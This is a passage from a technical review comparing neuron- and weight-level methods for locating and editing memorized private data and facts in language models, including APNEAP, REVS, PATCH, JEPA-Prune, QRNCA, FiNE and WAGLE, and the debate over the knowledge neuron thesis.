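Nearly all of the improvement comes from the new edit, shifting. Exposure was 9.44 with shifting alone and 11.72 with synthetic texts alone. Adding the synthetic texts to shifting did have one visible benefit, as the number of memorized phone numbers that became more exposed fell from three to zero.

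Retraining without the private data protected phone numbers much better than APNEAP did. It also protected email addresses better, lowering their mean reciprocal rank from 88.47% to 39.47%, while APNEAP lowered it to 71.55%. Wu and colleagues write that APNEAP can match or beat retraining, which is true of perplexity but not of these privacy results.

APNEAP reduces exposure further when it shifts more neurons. With more than 2,500 shifted, exposure fell to 2.71 bits at a perplexity of 10.20, whereas zeroing that many gave an exposure of 8.18 bits and a perplexity of 16.74. With more than 3,500 shifted, exposure fell to 1.39 bits, which is about the level of a random ranking and lower than the 3.44 bits in the retrained model, which had never seen the private data. Removing only the memorized numbers should leave exposure near 3.44 bits, so this edit probably also removed general knowledge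 of what phone numbers look like.

### Rewriting the output weights

In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) edit the model's weights, specifically its value vectors, instead of applying a shift while the model runs. For each private text, they target the two rarest tokens, since an attacker who is missing any token can't recover the whole text. From the neurons most active on the prompt, they choose those whose value vectors promote the target token most. They convert each value vector into scores for the whole vocabulary, lower the target token's score until the token falls below a chosen rank, and convert the scores back into a value vector. Choosing neurons this way worked better than choosing them by gradient or at random.

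REVS was also tested more realistically than DEPN, because its model, GPT-J-6B, had memorized real email addresses during its original training. For nearly all targeted addresses, the edit pushed at least one token out of the model's top 100 candidates. The side effect was the opposite of the seesaw, as the model still produced only 69% of the memorized addresses that the edit was meant to leave alone. Losing these addresses does no harm, but it shows that the edit reached well beyond its targets.

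Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, calculate a change to the feed-forward output weights that makes the model give a dummy answer, such as "mail@domain.com", in place of the real one. They spread the change over all the layers instead of selecting neurons, and each layer's share is proportional to how closely its running total of feed-forward outputs points toward the model's final vector. In some settings, the edit reduced the success rate of extraction attacks to zero.

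### Cutting connections: PATCH

Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, edit connections between components rather than single neurons. They look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. For each of three types of private detail (names, locations and race), they take 1,000 passages from European Court of Human Rights cases and swap the detail for another of the same type, such as "Berlin" for "New York". They then use a method based on integrated gradients to score how much each connection contributes to predicting the original detail. They keep the top 5% or 1% of connections for each type, find those that all three types share, and either remove their signal or replace it with its average.

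Hughes and colleagues tested the edit by having each model write 10,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the private details that also appeared in the training data. They excluded details the model had already produced before training on the court cases. This count reflects a real leak more closely than exposure does, because it includes only details the model outputs.

GPT-2 Large revealed about 11% of the private details in its training data. PATCH lowered this to about 1.8% and raised perplexity by less than one point. APNEAP lowered it only to 7.1%. Differential privacy lowered it to 5.4% but raised perplexity from 9.1 to 12.0. PATCH's reductions across models are given as 80% to 86% in the paper's results section, but as "up to 65%" in its abstract.

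Combining PATCH with differential privacy lowered leakage further, but it also gave an attacker more reason to trust the details that GPT-2 Large did produce. The model revealed only about 1% of the private details, and roughly 80% of the details it produced were real.

Hughes and colleagues also offer an explanation for the seesaw. The circuits for two types of detail shared 54% to 96% of their components but only 23% to 50% of their connections, so editing a shared component to protect one type could disturb another. But Wu and colleagues counted the seesaw between phone numbers, which are all the same type of detail. Sharing also explains why an edit would affect other data, but not why it would make them *more* exposed. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Hughes and colleagues report no test of cutting random connections, a control that any privacy editor needs after the result in BERT.

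### Comparing with a model that never saw the names

In *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) introduce JEPA-Prune, which compares two copies of a model to separate neurons that help with one person's name from those that help with names in general. They train the leaking copy on the real records and the other on the same records with every private detail replaced by an invented word or a mask. The second copy learns how legal cases or reviews are written without learning who they are about.

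The method has four steps:

1. Find records where the private model picks out the correct name from 50 candidates and the original, untrained-on-these-records model doesn't.
2. Give the private model the real record and give the comparison model a version with placeholders such as "[FIRSTNAME]". Measure how far apart their internal vectors are.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron in the private model adds to this distance. Repeat with the placeholder version as the private model's input.
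4. Zero the neurons that contribute specifically when the real name is present, using a vote across records as in DEPN.

If a neuron contributes C with the real name and C′ with the placeholder, its specificity is

S = (C − C′) / (|C| + |C′| + ε)

where ε is a small constant for each record that keeps neurons with negligible contributions from scoring highly. Suppose one neuron contributes 0.50 with the name and 0.45 without it, while another contributes 0.10 and 0.02. Ignoring ε, the first scores 0.05 and the second 0.67. The first neuron has the larger effect, but most of it has nothing to do with the name, so JEPA-Prune prefers the second.

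Shaaban and Elmahallawy included a random-neuron control, which PATCH lacks, and made it stricter than DEPN's by drawing the random neurons from the same layers, and in the same proportions, as the selected neurons. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on a synthetic dataset of personal details. A random guess in the 50-name test would be right 2% of the time.

| Edit | Share of neurons zeroed | Correct name picked from 50 | Training names extracted | Perplexity on new text, relative to unedited model |
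|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.9% | 474 | 1.00 |
| Random neurons | 1.6% | 21.6% | 489 | 1.15 |
| JEPA-Prune | 1.6% | 8.6% | 59 | 0.86 |
| DEPN | 0.74% | 3.0% | 91 | 258 |

Random zeroing again had a large effect on the ranking test, cutting accuracy almost in half. But it did not reduce the number of names the model wrote out, while JEPA-Prune removed 88% of them. This is the best evidence from these methods that choosing the right neurons matters. Perplexity on new text also improved, which suggests the edit removed some of the model's overfitting to its training records.

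JEPA-Prune's advantage depends on the model. In Llama-3.2-1B on the same data, accuracy was 5.98% both after zeroing 1.6% of neurons at random and after zeroing 0.8% with JEPA-Prune, and the random edit raised perplexity slightly less. On Yelp reviews, zeroing 0.8% of neurons with JEPA-Prune multiplied that model's perplexity by 55.

DEPN's figures in this comparison need caution. On Yelp reviews, it zeroed only about 50 of Llama-3.2-1B's 163,840 neurons but multiplied perplexity by 756, so it must have selected neurons on which the whole model depends. Yet when Dong and colleagues ran DEPN on Llama-3.1-8B, average perplexity rose by only 14%, while Shaaban and Elmahallawy report increases of more than a thousandfold for the same model. The two teams must have adapted the method differently. Shaaban and Elmahallawy had to replace BERT's masked-word predictions with next-token predictions,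 and they scaled activations at every position instead of only at the target. Their result shows that adapting DEPN to newer models can damage them, but it doesn't show that the original method does.

JEPA-Prune protects only the type of data used in the search. After an edit based on people's names in Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell from 11.96% to 5.32% on names, but only from 33.89% to 33.55% on organizations and from 15.47% to 13.26% on locations. The model's owner also needs the original records, with the private details marked, and has to train the comparison model. Shaaban and Elmahallawy warn that the removed details may resurface if someone trains the model further or compresses its weights to a lower numerical precision.

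## Other scoring rules, including those based on weight changes

A GPT-style model has no blank to fill in, so researchers who apply these scores to one usually measure each neuron at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. It is harder to adapt the scores to long answers with many tokens, to the gated layers in newer models, and to the models' much larger size. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 feed-forward neurons, or 352,256 neurons, nearly ten times as many as the smaller BERT. Scaling each neuron separately in 20 steps would take about 7 million gradient passes per prompt, while scaling all the neurons in a layer together takes 640.

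### A different starting point for the sweep

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) presents AMIG, a method that starts the sweep at the neuron's activation on an altered prompt, w′, instead of at zero, and ends it at the neuron's actual activation, w̄. AMIG alters the prompt by replacing one word at a time, with a mask token for BERT-type models and an end-of-sequence token for GPT-type models. It adds up the scores for all the words, so a five-word prompt needs five sweeps instead of one.

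This helps with neurons that are active on almost any text, because the score no longer includes their usual activation. However, the sum printed in the paper multiplies the average gradient by w̄ instead of w̄ − w′. If a neuron has an activation of 2.4 on "The capital of Ireland is" and 2.3 when "Ireland" is hidden, a program that used the printed sum would give it a score 24 times too large and lose most of the benefit.

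AMIG also divides each neuron's score by the total for its layer. A neuron that scores 0.01 in a layer with a total of 0.02 therefore ranks above one that scores 0.1 in a layer with a total of 0.4. This could partly explain why AMIG found knowledge neurons in the early, middle and final layers of a multilingual GPT model.

To test the method, Chen and colleagues suppressed and boosted the selected neurons. For each edit, they divided the average change in the correct answer's probability by the change for an unrelated fact, then added the two ratios. On English facts, AMIG raised this sum from 3.94 to 4.04 in multilingual BERT and from 5.21 to 5.60 in the GPT model. On Chinese facts, it raised the sum from 5.58 to 10.29 in BERT and from 5.44 to 7.86 in GPT. A sum of 4 means the edits changed the intended fact only about twice as much as an unrelated one, which is not very specific. AMIG also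 adjusts its cut-off for each language, so the larger gain in Chinese may not come from the new baseline. *The Knowledge Microscope* later found that removing features from sparse autoencoders lowered the answer's probability about 1.9 times as much as removing AMIG's neurons.

### Long answers as multiple choice

*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) presents a method called QRNCA. To avoid scoring long answers token by token, QRNCA makes each question multiple-choice, with wrong options taken from other answers in the same field, and tells the model to reply with only a letter. The answer is then a single token, so the usual sweep works. QRNCA uses three prompt templates and shuffles the options to avoid selecting neurons that merely favour a particular letter.

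In a gated layer, an activation is f × g, where f is a linear function of the input and g is the gate. QRNCA sweeps f and leaves g fixed. In theory, sweeping g would give the same score, because scaling either factor scales the product equally. Chen and colleagues report that f worked better, possibly because of a detail in their implementation.

QRNCA then discounts neurons that appear for many questions. If there are N questions and a neuron is on the lists for n of them, its score is multiplied by

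log(N / (n + 1))

With 100 questions, the multiplier is 3.9 for a neuron on one list, 0.7 for a neuron on 49 lists, and 0 for a neuron on 99 lists. QRNCA also removes any neuron on more than 30% of the lists. Many of these "common neurons" promote words such as "and", punctuation marks or option letters. Unlike QRNCA, DEPN's vote favours neurons that recur across different people's data.

Finding the neurons for one question took 120 seconds on average. The table shows how much zeroing them changed the probability of the correct answer in Llama-2-7B, divided by the change for unrelated questions:

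| Method | School subjects | Facts in six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Neurons score, adapted to multiple choice | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| QRNCA without the discount | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| QRNCA without removing common neurons | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| QRNCA | 5.6 | 36.0 |

Much of this improvement follows from the design, since excluding neurons that appear for other questions is bound to reduce the effect on those questions. A more independent measure is how often an edit flips the model's answer between right and wrong. Zeroing QRNCA's neurons flipped the answer for 18.2% of the subject questions and 24.8% of the language questions, compared with 3.8% and 16.0% for neurons chosen by the older score. But the questions were multiple choice, so the model only had to recognize the right answer, and writing it out might depend on other neurons.

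### Scores from a single forward pass

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid gradients altogether. They take the running total x just before a feed-forward layer adds its output, and treat it as if it were the model's final vector. Multiplying it by the output matrix and applying softmax gives a probability for the answer. They then add one neuron's contribution, its activation a times its value vector v, and measure the change:

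score = log p(answer | x + av) − log p(answer | x)

In the toy layer from the first section, x is (1, 2) and "Dublin" has a probability of 27%. Adding neuron 1's contribution raises this to 72%, so the neuron's score is log(0.72/0.27), or about 0.99. Yu and Ananiadou also split the output of each attention head into weighted vectors, which lets them score attention and feed-forward neurons on the same scale.

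They use logarithms because the plain probability barely changes until late in the network. When they moved from the first vector to the last in 60 equal steps in Llama-7B, the log-probability rose steadily over the first 40 steps, while the probability rose mainly over the last 20. Scoring by plain probability therefore selected neurons only in layers 23 to 31, while the log score also selected some as early as layer 17.

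To compare eight scores, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons for each question. These are the average probabilities of the correct answer for six of the scores:

| How the neurons were chosen | GPT-2 Large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Not edited | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
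| Activation × 1/rank of the answer in the value vector | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1/rank of the answer alone | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Activation alone | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The new score did best, but only by a small margin. The comparison includes no gradient-based method, so it doesn't show whether the new score, which takes less compute, works as well as a gradient sweep.

Zeroing 200 attention neurons and 100 feed-forward neurons per question lowered the probability of the correct answer by over 99%, but the other neurons can also contribute a lot. For questions about languages in Llama-7B, the positive scores of the feed-forward neurons add up to 77.4, and the top 200 neurons account for only 8.2 of that. Negative scores cancel most of the 77.4, leaving a total of 2.5. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, removing a few of the largest positive ones can be enough to make the total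 negative.

The score misses neurons that help by activating later ones. To find these "query neurons", Yu and Ananiadou multiply an earlier neuron's value vector by a later neuron's input weights. A large result means the first neuron helps activate the second. Their search includes neurons at earlier words in the prompt, which the Knowledge Neurons method doesn't score. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for random neurons.

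*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FiNE, which uses an even simpler score. It multiplies the neuron's activation by the amount its value vector adds to the answer token's score before softmax. For "Dublin", neuron 1 in the toy layer gets 1.95 and neuron 2 gets 0. If the answer has several tokens, FiNE selects the top neurons for each token and combines the lists.

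FiNE's score leaves out the neuron's effect on competing words. Yu and Ananiadou give an example in which four words have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A neuron that adds 3 to the first and 1 to each of the others raises the first word's probability from 3% to 20%. A neuron that adds 6 to the first and 4 to each of the others has the same effect, but FiNE would give it twice the score.

After choosing the neurons, FiNE trains a change to their value vectors that makes the model give a new answer. Pan and colleagues compared it with ROME, which edits a whole feed-forward weight matrix in one layer, on made-up changes to facts in Llama-2-7B:

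| Edit | Gives the new answer | Gives it when the subject has another name | Keeps other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Neurons | 21.3% | 21.8% | 73.7% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
| FiNE with random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |

FiNE changes about 97,000 weights per fact, while ROME changes 45 million. It is also four to six times faster than ROME and a related method at 32-bit precision. The random-neuron row shows that most of FiNE's advantage in leaving other facts unchanged doesn't come from the score. The score mainly helps the edit carry over to other names for the subject, where it adds 16 percentage points.

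### Training a mask

The scores so far rank neurons one by one. In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead search for a set of neurons to switch off together. They freeze the model's weights and give each neuron (here including units in the attention layers) a mask, a number close to 0 or 1 that determines whether the neuron stays on. They then train the masks to make private tokens less likely, preserve predictions on ordinary text, and switch off as few neurons as possible. A strict choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so they sample each mask from a distribution that training can shift toward either end.

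The joint search can find pairs of neurons where either one is enough to produce the answer, which testing one neuron at a time misses. The random masks sometimes turn down one of the pair, which reveals the effect of the other, so training can learn to switch off both. If the answer needs both neurons, switching off one is enough to break recall, and the penalty on the number of neurons discourages switching off the other. The mask therefore finds a small set of neurons that breaks recall, but it can leave out others that contribute just as much.

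In the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, the masks lowered accuracy on private tokens in the Enron emails from 45.8% to 5.6%, while accuracy on other text fell from 55.6% to 52.4%. Unlearning through further training did worse on both, with 19.2% on private tokens and 51.8% on other text. On court cases, the masks lowered accuracy on private tokens from 31.9% to 18.1%, but accuracy on other text fell from 59.1% to 50.2%. The comparison includes neither DEPN nor random neurons.

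Removing nearly all the memorized details from the court cases took about 3.5% of the neurons, but accuracy on other text started to fall at 2%. The masks for two different sets of dates overlapped heavily, more than the masks for different types of detail did. So the neurons seem tied to a type of information, such as dates, more than to any one person. These neurons were spread almost evenly over the layers, whereas DEPN's were mostly near the top.

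### Scoring weights by their gradients

Unlearning methods usually train a model further on a "forget" loss, which falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted text. The gradient of this loss shows which weights such training would change most. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, use it to choose which individual weights to update. Their score for a weight θ is

S = θ × g_f − (1/γ) × g_r × g_f

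where g_f is the gradient of the forget loss for that weight, g_r is the gradient of a loss on text the model should still handle well, and γ is a constant. The first term estimates how much the forget loss depends on the weight. The second adjusts for how the weight would have to change to preserve performance on the other text. WAGLE keeps the weights whose scores are furthest from zero and freezes the rest, so it needs gradients for two sets of text but no sweep.

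The first term is closely related to activation scores. A neuron with activation a and value vector v adds av to the running total, so the gradient for each weight in v is a times the gradient for the matching number in the total. Summing each weight times its gradient therefore gives the activation times its gradient. At a single position, apart from the choice of loss, this is the Knowledge Neurons score computed with one gradient instead of a sweep. The weight gradient alone can give a very different ranking.

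Suppose the rest of a model gives "Dublin" a score of 0 and "Cork" a score of 1. Neuron X has an activation of 1 and a value-vector weight of 2 for "Dublin". Neuron Y has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2. Both have a weight of 0 for "Cork". The score for "Dublin" is then 1 × 2 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6, and its probability is 83%. If the forget loss is log P, the gradient for each neuron's "Dublin" weight is its activation times 1 − P, or 0.17:

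| Measure | Neuron X | Neuron Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sweep, P(w̄) − P(0) | 0.43 | 0.10 | X |
| Weight gradient | 0.17 | 0.50 | Y |
| Weight × gradient (first term in WAGLE) | 0.34 | 0.10 | X |

The sweep ranks X first because X currently contributes most to the answer. The weight gradient ranks Y first because Y is more active, so a small change to its weight has a larger effect. An unlearning step that subtracts half of each gradient reduces X's weight only slightly, from 2 to 1.92, but reduces Y's from 0.2 to −0.05. If only these two weights change, the probability of "Dublin" falls to 68%, and nine-tenths of the drop in its score comes from Y.

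WAGLE's ranking depends on γ. If g_r is the same for both weights, the second term favours Y. Jia and colleagues set γ to one millionth on two benchmarks, which multiplies that term by a million and probably makes it dominate. They set γ to 10,000 for removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books, so the first term should dominate and X should rank first.

The WAGLE paper tests its method on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about fictional authors. With an aggressive unlearning method called NPO, average forgetting scores were almost identical whether the updates covered all the weights (0.958), a random selection (0.955) or WAGLE's selection (0.960). The model's average scores for other abilities differed more, at 0.562 with all the weights, 0.423 with the random selection and 0.619 with WAGLE's. With a gentler method called GradDiff, these three averages were all between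 0.808 and 0.813. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the model forgot slightly more when GradDiff updated only WAGLE's selection than when it updated all the weights, and accuracy on a general knowledge test was 55.3% rather than 44.6%.

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) combines the two approaches. It selects neurons with an activation sweep based on DEPN's, then trains only those neurons' value vectors and the attention layers. On TOFU, adding this selection to the same unlearning method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on facts it should keep from 72.3% to 78.0%. It also raised the share of questions the model still answered when it should have forgotten them, from 10.3% to 20%. The score printed in the paper has the opposite sign to DEPN's because it uses the gradient of the loss instead of the log-probability. Unless the code reverses the sign, the method selects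 neurons that make the unwanted text less likely.

### Following a text through training

Gradients from a finished model show what further training would change, not how the model learned the text. Studying how it learned the text requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The simplest approach is to subtract the weights at one checkpoint from those at the next, but the difference mixes the effects of many texts. For Pythia, a family of open models, even a single training step uses about 2 million tokens.

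Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, instead simulate one training step at each Pythia checkpoint, with the text they want to study added to the batch. They split the resulting change in the model's loss on that text among the weights:

change in loss = −(Φ₁u₁ + Φ₂u₂ + … + Φₙuₙ)

Here uᵢ is the amount the step subtracts from weight i, and Φᵢ is that weight's average gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. If a step subtracts 0.1 from a weight with an average gradient of 0.5, that weight's contribution is −0.05. This is integrated gradients applied to weights, with the old weights as the baseline instead of zero. It comes much closer than DEPN to tracing parameter updates.

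They can also separate the part of the update due to the text itself from the part due to other texts. For each model, they studied 64 memorized texts and 64 others. A text counted as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, could reproduce the next 32 exactly. In Pythia-1B, the loss on memorized texts that appeared more than five times in the training data separated from the loss on the non-memorized texts by step 256. For memorized texts that appeared five times or fewer, it separated by step 1,000. Both steps are in the first 1% of training.

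Updates from the other training data tended to undo the memorization of frequently repeated texts, especially in the lower layers, but had little net effect on the rarer ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the frequently repeated texts need repetition to repair what other training overwrites. At step 10,000, a simple classifier using the loss alone distinguished memorized texts from the others with 84.4% accuracy. Adding measures from the decomposition raised accuracy to 90.6%. In the largest model, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

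Eichin and colleagues then zeroed the weights that had contributed most to memorization, leaving out the input embeddings because zeroing those damaged the whole model. Using scores from as early as step 2,000, they could remove almost all word-for-word recall from the final Pythia-1B by zeroing at most 0.02% of its weights. With scores from later in training, zeroing a tenth as many weights was enough, and the loss on the control texts rose by less than 0.1.

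Surprisingly, most of the weights that removed recall were in attention layers, although the memorized texts' own updates had their strongest effect in the feed-forward layers. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to remove recall. A head that matters for so many unrelated texts is more likely to perform a step that all of them need, such as copying from context, than to store each one. Because Pythia's developers did not release the optimizer's internal state, Eichin and colleagues' simulation also leaves out momentum, the part of each update carried over from earlier steps, and uses an estimate of how the optimizer scaled the rest.

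## Whether the selected neurons hold facts or word patterns

The Knowledge Neurons method can score any prediction that is a single token, whether or not the token expresses a fact. Niu and colleagues used this to test the knowledge neuron thesis, the claim that models recall facts from feed-forward weights that work like a key-value memory. They call the thesis an oversimplification at best, and argue as follows:

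1. The method finds neurons for a rule of English grammar as readily as for facts.
2. The neurons for grammar and for facts are similar in number, consistency and layer, so the model may well handle both through the same mechanism.
3. Zeroing the grammar neurons rarely changes the model's choice, and editing knowledge neurons often fails to change a fact, so the rest of the model must make the final decision.
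4. The grammar neurons also affect words that merely tend to occur with plurals, so they follow word use and not the rule.
5. Edits to feed-forward weights don't carry over to synonyms or to the reverse of a fact, as a change in knowledge should.

They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" that do not amount to knowledge.

### Two neurons for grammatical number

The main experiment uses BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". Niu and colleagues blanked out "those" and scored each of BERT's neurons by how much it raised the probability of that word. They tested 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those", each in 1,000 different sentences. They then selected neurons by the same cut-offs that Dai and colleagues used for facts.

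Two neurons stood out because one was selected only with plural determiners and the other only with singular ones. Neuron 1094 in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers was selected for every combination with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in the eleventh layer was selected for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and for none of the plural ones. (A fuller table in the paper gives 88% and 81%.) Zeroing the plural neuron made all the plural words tested less likely, including "two" and "several", which were not used in the search. It also made most singular words more likely. Zeroing the singular neuron had roughly the opposite effect, but weaker.

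Neuron 1835 in the last layer complicates the result slightly. It was on the list for about 90% of the singular combinations, a higher share than neuron 2096 in the same table. Niu and colleagues left it out because it was also on a few of the lists for "these", and zeroing it didn't separate singular words from plural ones.

The two neurons also seem specific to choosing the word before the noun, not to grammatical number in general. When Niu and colleagues blanked out the noun instead, so that BERT had to choose between "store" and "stores", they found 34 neurons for singular nouns and 27 for plural nouns, and neither of the original two was among them. This fits their view that the method finds neurons that promote particular output words.

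Their evidence about co-occurrence is harder to interpret. Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can modify a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plurals. Words such as "all" and "any" showed similar, smaller effects. Niu and colleagues attribute this to superficial cues such as how often words occur together. But "scattered" occurs with plurals because of what it means, so zeroing a neuron that responded to the idea of several things would have the same effect. Separating the two explanations would require words that often occur with plurals for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

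### Large shifts in probability, few changed choices

BERT preferred the grammatical word in all of the main test's sentence pairs before the edit and in 94.8% of them after it. This 5.2% change was the largest across four versions of the test, and the smallest was 2.0%.

The probabilities moved much more than this suggests. In one comparison, the edit multiplied the probability of "this" by 4.2 and divided that of "these" by 2.2, so the odds of "this" against "these" rose about ninefold. But if "these" was 100 times as likely as "this" before the edit, it would still be about 11 times as likely afterwards. Two neurons can therefore strongly influence a choice without being necessary for it.

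For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, who compared ways of giving a model a new answer. Their measure of reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives that answer. Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which its answer stays the same. They tested T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion, on two sets of facts:

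| Edit | Model | Facts | Reliability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Neurons | T5-XL | ZsRE | 22.51% | 16.43% |
| Knowledge Neurons | GPT-J | ZsRE | 11.34% | 90.03% |
| Knowledge Neurons | T5-XL | CounterFact | 47.86% | 57.10% |
| Knowledge Neurons | GPT-J | CounterFact | 1.66% | 58.28% |
| ROME | GPT-J | ZsRE | 99.18% | 99.19% |
| ROME | GPT-J | CounterFact | 99.80% | 93.61% |

The Knowledge Neurons edit did badly in both respects. In the first row, it failed on more than three-quarters of the new answers and changed over 80% of the unrelated ones. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) found similarly poor results in a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA. The edit scored 4.63 out of 100 for overlap with the intended answer with English examples and 3.09 with Chinese ones, while ordinary further training scored 20.46 and 9.54.

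Niu and colleagues consider these reliability scores too low to support the knowledge neuron thesis. Their judgment is fair if the thesis is that a handful of neurons holds each fact. The scores are much weaker evidence against storage in feed-forward layers generally, because ROME changes only feed-forward weights and succeeded almost every time in the same model, GPT-J. Editing four neurons would also fail to change a fact spread over hundreds.

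### Reversed facts and synonyms

Niu and colleagues then tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, where its reliability was at least 96%. After changing a country's capital, for example Canada's from Ottawa to Rome, they reversed the question and asked which country the new capital belonged to. The models preferred the answer that matched the edit (Canada rather than Italy) in only 24% to 34% of cases. When they changed a person's field from philosophy to linguistics, the models preferred "linguist" to "philosopher" in 52% to 58% of cases.

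Yao and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-J, which answered 46% of reversed questions correctly after a ROME edit. When they instead put the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 93% correctly. So the model can draw the inference, but it usually doesn't when the new fact is edited into its weights.

This is a good reason not to call the edited association knowledge in the everyday sense, because someone who believed that Rome was the capital of Canada would also accept that Canada's capital was Rome. But a key-value memory would fail in the same way. An entry that returns "Rome" when the input matches "capital of Canada" doesn't affect what the model returns for "Rome is the capital of", which matches a different key. The failures are therefore compatible with storage in feed-forward layers, if each direction and each wording can have its own entry.

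### Does finding grammar rule out facts?

The grammar result is consistent with feed-forward layers storing facts. A layer with 3,072 neurons could contain some that help with grammar and others that help recall capital cities, and a score that measures influence on the next word would identify both.

The short lists are also weak evidence, since the procedure adjusts its thresholds to produce them. The same neuron is selected for nearly every plural noun and never for a singular one, which is more informative because the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

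The experiment removes one argument that the neurons store facts. If the method also finds neurons for "these", then finding neurons for "Dublin" is no evidence that those neurons contain anything about Ireland. That evidence has to come from tests of what the neurons do.

The inference from similar lists to a shared mechanism is even weaker. Niu and colleagues compare how many neurons pass the filter, which layers they are in, and how consistent the scores are across prompts. Their consistency measure is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. In BERT, it is between 0.55 and 0.67 for the grammar tests with "this" and "these". For facts, it ranges from 0.21 to 0.87 depending on the relation, so almost any result for grammar would have counted as similar. In GPT-2, the four grammar tests score between 0.15 and 0.24, below all 34 factual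 relations, which score between 0.27 and 0.76.

Later work also points to separate mechanisms. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits, the sets of connections that a model relies on for a task. It finds little overlap between circuits for formal tasks, which depend on the rules and patterns of language, and circuits for functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital. The functional tasks are also written in language, but their circuits did not contain the formal ones, which they should have if these tasks simply added factual recall to grammar.

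Models may also represent grammar more generally than the two neurons in BERT suggest. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested 67 points of grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each point, they selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Zeroing these units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units, though the drop ranged from 0.76% to 20.91% across models. The units for sentences with the wrong determiner and for sentences with the wrong noun overlapped by 86%, whereas the Knowledge Neurons method found different neurons for the two cases in BERT.

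The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues mainly studied the numbers in the running total, not feed-forward neurons. But they suggest that the answer depends on the method. A score based on the probability of one output word tends to find neurons that promote that word, while comparing grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can find units that respond to the grammatical rule.

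The distinction between knowledge and word patterns matters less for privacy than Niu and colleagues' argument might suggest. If some weights make a model write Ann's phone number after her name, her number is exposed whether or not this counts as knowledge.

### The routing interpretation

*Darkness Visible* argues that such neurons help determine how a layer adjusts a prediction, a role it calls routing, while the fact itself comes from elsewhere. The claim is about the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a next-token model with 12 layers.

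The argument builds on Balogh's earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026). Balogh ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model and measured how far the layer's output on each token departed from the best linear formula. Seven neurons were active on 75% to 99% of the tokens where the formula worked well, but on only 16% to 26% of those where it worked worst. Neuron 2123 showed the opposite pattern, active on 0.4% of the tokens where the formula worked well and 80.7% of those where it worked worst. It was active on 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven was, and on 0.5% when all seven were. The largest such gap in 1,000 random groups of neurons with broadly similar activity was 53.5 percentage points.

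*Darkness Visible* adds 19 neurons, which brings the group to 27. Some push the output toward common words such as "the" and "and". Others suppress wrong candidates or respond to paragraph and clause boundaries. The layer raises the probability of the correct next word by an average of 19 percentage points when none of the seven usually active neurons is active, but lowers it by 2 points when all seven are.

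There is limited evidence for the switch that the word "routing" suggests. Zeroing neuron 2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, and zeroing all the neurons in the group except the usual seven raises it by only 2.1%. The paper acknowledges this and describes neuron 2123 as a vote counter whose removal doesn't change the election. The two papers also report different figures for how often the neuron is active. In the first, its activation is above 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and above 1 on 6.2%, while the second gives 11.3% for activations above 1.

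### The same neurons for Paris and Jupiter

When *Darkness Visible* ranked neurons by Dai and colleagues' score, an average of 7.3 of the top 20 for each factual prompt belonged to this group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance.

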